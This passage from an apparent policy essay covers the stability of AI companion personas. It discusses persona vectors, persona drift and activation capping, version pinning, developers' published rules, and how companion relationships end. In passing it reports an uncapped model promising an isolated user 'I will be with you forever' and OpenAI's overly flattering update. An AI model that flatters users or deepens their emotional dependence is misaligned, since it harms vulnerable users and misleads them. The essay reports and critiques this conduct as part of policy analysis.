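Companies can train a persona by giving a model many examples of how the character should and should not behave, but they cannot fully control the result. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about OpenAI's approach, says that model behaviour comes from both explicit design decisions and how those decisions generalize, sometimes in unintended ways.

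Persona vectors offer a more direct method. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers record a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

A company can steer the model with this vector, as Kirk's team did with theirs, or only monitor the model by measuring how strongly its activations point in the vector's direction. By monitoring, the company could detect a change in the model's personality after further training, before any user sees it.

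In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study persona drift in three openly available models. They calculated the difference between a model's activations as its default helpful assistant and its average activations when playing hundreds of other characters. They then tracked this measure through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures were among the messages that caused the most drift. If companion bots behave the same way, they are least stable when their users are upset.

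A model can also drift from its assigned character back to its default assistant persona. When the team told one model to play a crooked information broker, it gradually dropped the role as the user asked for practical explanations. A romantic companion might lose its character in the same way when its user asks for help with her taxes.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. Whenever the measure falls below a chosen floor, the software adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back:

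new activations = old activations + (floor − measure) × assistant direction

If the floor is 5 and the measure is 3, the software adds 2 units, but if the measure is 6, it changes nothing. When prompts told the models to play harmful characters, this capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests, including one of emotional intelligence. In a separate conversation, one model without capping promised an isolated user, "I will be with you forever". With capping, it still offered support but encouraged contact with other people.

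The method would need changes before a companion app could use it. Lu and colleagues kept the models close to an assistant persona, but an app would need to keep its bot close to a particular companion's persona. They did not measure whether warmth stayed consistent, and none of their models was among the most advanced. Requiring a minimum level of warmth could also recreate the problem of constant tone by keeping a bot cheerful after a death.

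Version pinning is simpler. An app that rents its model from another company keeps using one exact version after newer ones come out. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no changes to its service for outside developers at the time, so apps built on the model could keep using it. But pinning only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. It also doesn't freeze the app's own filters, instructions or memory.

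Better memory design would prevent some apparent lapses in care. In every prompt, the app could include a short list of essential facts, such as the user's name, the people close to her and the limits she has set. It would then search its records only for other details. If she could see the list, she could correct it. The bot would still forget things that weren't on the list, and a file of intimate facts creates a privacy risk.

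### What developers' own rules require

Developers' published rules deal more with how close a relationship becomes than with how steady it is. OpenAI forbids its models from engaging in relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones, and from escalating emotional closeness on their own initiative. Neither users nor outside developers can override these rules. But OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow its published rules.

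OpenAI says it has updated the document twice since that October 2025 version. The December 2025 update added principles for teenagers. The August 2026 update expanded those principles and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which could support honest statements about memory.

OpenAI also lists frequent changes in tone. On January 22, 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. On February 10, it made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, it updated the model's successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Each change may have been an improvement, but someone who used ChatGPT as a companion would have had to adjust three times in two months. Users can choose a style and adjust its warmth in the settings, but the same settings may produce a different manner in the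 next version.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes a passage about helping Claude to be "stable and existentially secure". The passage is about how Claude interprets itself. A model that is harder to unsettle might also be a steadier companion, but the passage is not a promise to users that Claude's tone will stay the same between versions.

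### Endings that people can accept

Even with notice, a personality change can be harder to accept if users don't know whether it is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed about 800 posts, drawn from five Reddit communities, about losing an AI companion. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to repair the bot, for example by copying old conversations into another service. One described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who had ended the relationship themselves were more likely to find closure, perhaps partly because people tend to leave when they are ready.

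Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies assess how users are likely to experience an update before releasing it. They also suggest running the old and new models side by side for a while, having the bot mention the coming change, and letting users export a record of the relationship. Running both models could backfire if it keeps users hoping that the old one will stay. Setting an end date for the old model from the start should reduce this risk. OpenAI gave users a reason to keep hoping when it brought GPT-4o back.

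Some proposed designs build an ending into the relationship. In one, the companion is a cloud, a form that people expect to dissolve. After the user does something brave, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app suggests that she consider saying goodbye to the cloud. Nobody has tested whether this helps. Someone who fears rejection might learn that making a friend means losing the companion, which would make its affection conditional. It would be safer to let her decide when to leave and have the bot respond kindly whatever she chooses.

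The story told about a companion's ending may matter too. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) recall in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that children were upset when their Tamagotchis, digital pets popular in the 1990s, died of neglect. Other Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away. A company shutting down a companion could offer a similar ending to users who want one, as long as it also told them plainly what was happening to the software.

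### Objections

Steady warmth may itself be harmful. Knox and colleagues list "unconditional amiability" among the traits that could hurt users, even in a bot that corrects them or refuses harmful requests. They suggest that someone whose bot stays friendly however badly she treats it may lose patience with the friction of human relationships. Clause 3 could encourage this trait, so it should let the bot object to insults or end an abusive conversation, provided the bot follows the same rule each time and isn't colder the next day.

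Users may also become more dependent on a warm bot if it never lets them down. The draft doesn't require a high level of warmth, and attachment in Kirk's trial peaked at a fairly warm setting, so a company could choose a more reserved setting. But some people who would have left an unreliable bot will stay with a reliable one, and the draft can't prevent that. It therefore needs to be paired with a rule against escalating closeness, like OpenAI's. Even a small share of dependent users could be a large number of people. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

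An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company can train and test warmth and sycophancy independently. If so, a bot could be steadily warm without being sycophantic. But Kirk's steering vector raised both together, so a release check should also score sycophancy.

In a crisis, such as when a user mentions suicide during a flirtatious role-play, a bot has to drop its usual manner at once. In October 2025 OpenAI described routing some sensitive conversations to a different model, which could make the change more obvious. The requirement should allow the change, but the bot should have to explain it in a sentence, stay with the conversation and return to its usual manner afterwards. It would be a mistake for the bot to give a stock referral to professional help every time a user is sad. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional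 topics" as an example of a training rule that can backfire.

A notice period could also keep a dangerous persona in use. OpenAI reversed its excessively flattering update of April 2025 within days, but clause 5 would have kept that version available for another month. The clause needs an exception for urgent safety fixes. A company that uses the exception should tell users within a day what it changed and why, and give the regulator its evidence of the danger. Otherwise, it could describe any unpopular cost-cutting measure as a safety fix.

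Some users want a companion bot to play a jealous vampire or a sulky pirate. A ban on moody characters would spoil harmless fiction, so clause 2 should apply to the bot's own manner and not to a role the user has chosen. One design by Poonsiriwong and colleagues has a visible role-play label and a button to leave the story, which would help users distinguish the role from the bot's own manner. The auditor can test this by pressing the button during a quarrel with the character. The bot passes if it immediately returns to its usual regard for the user, without requiring an apology first.
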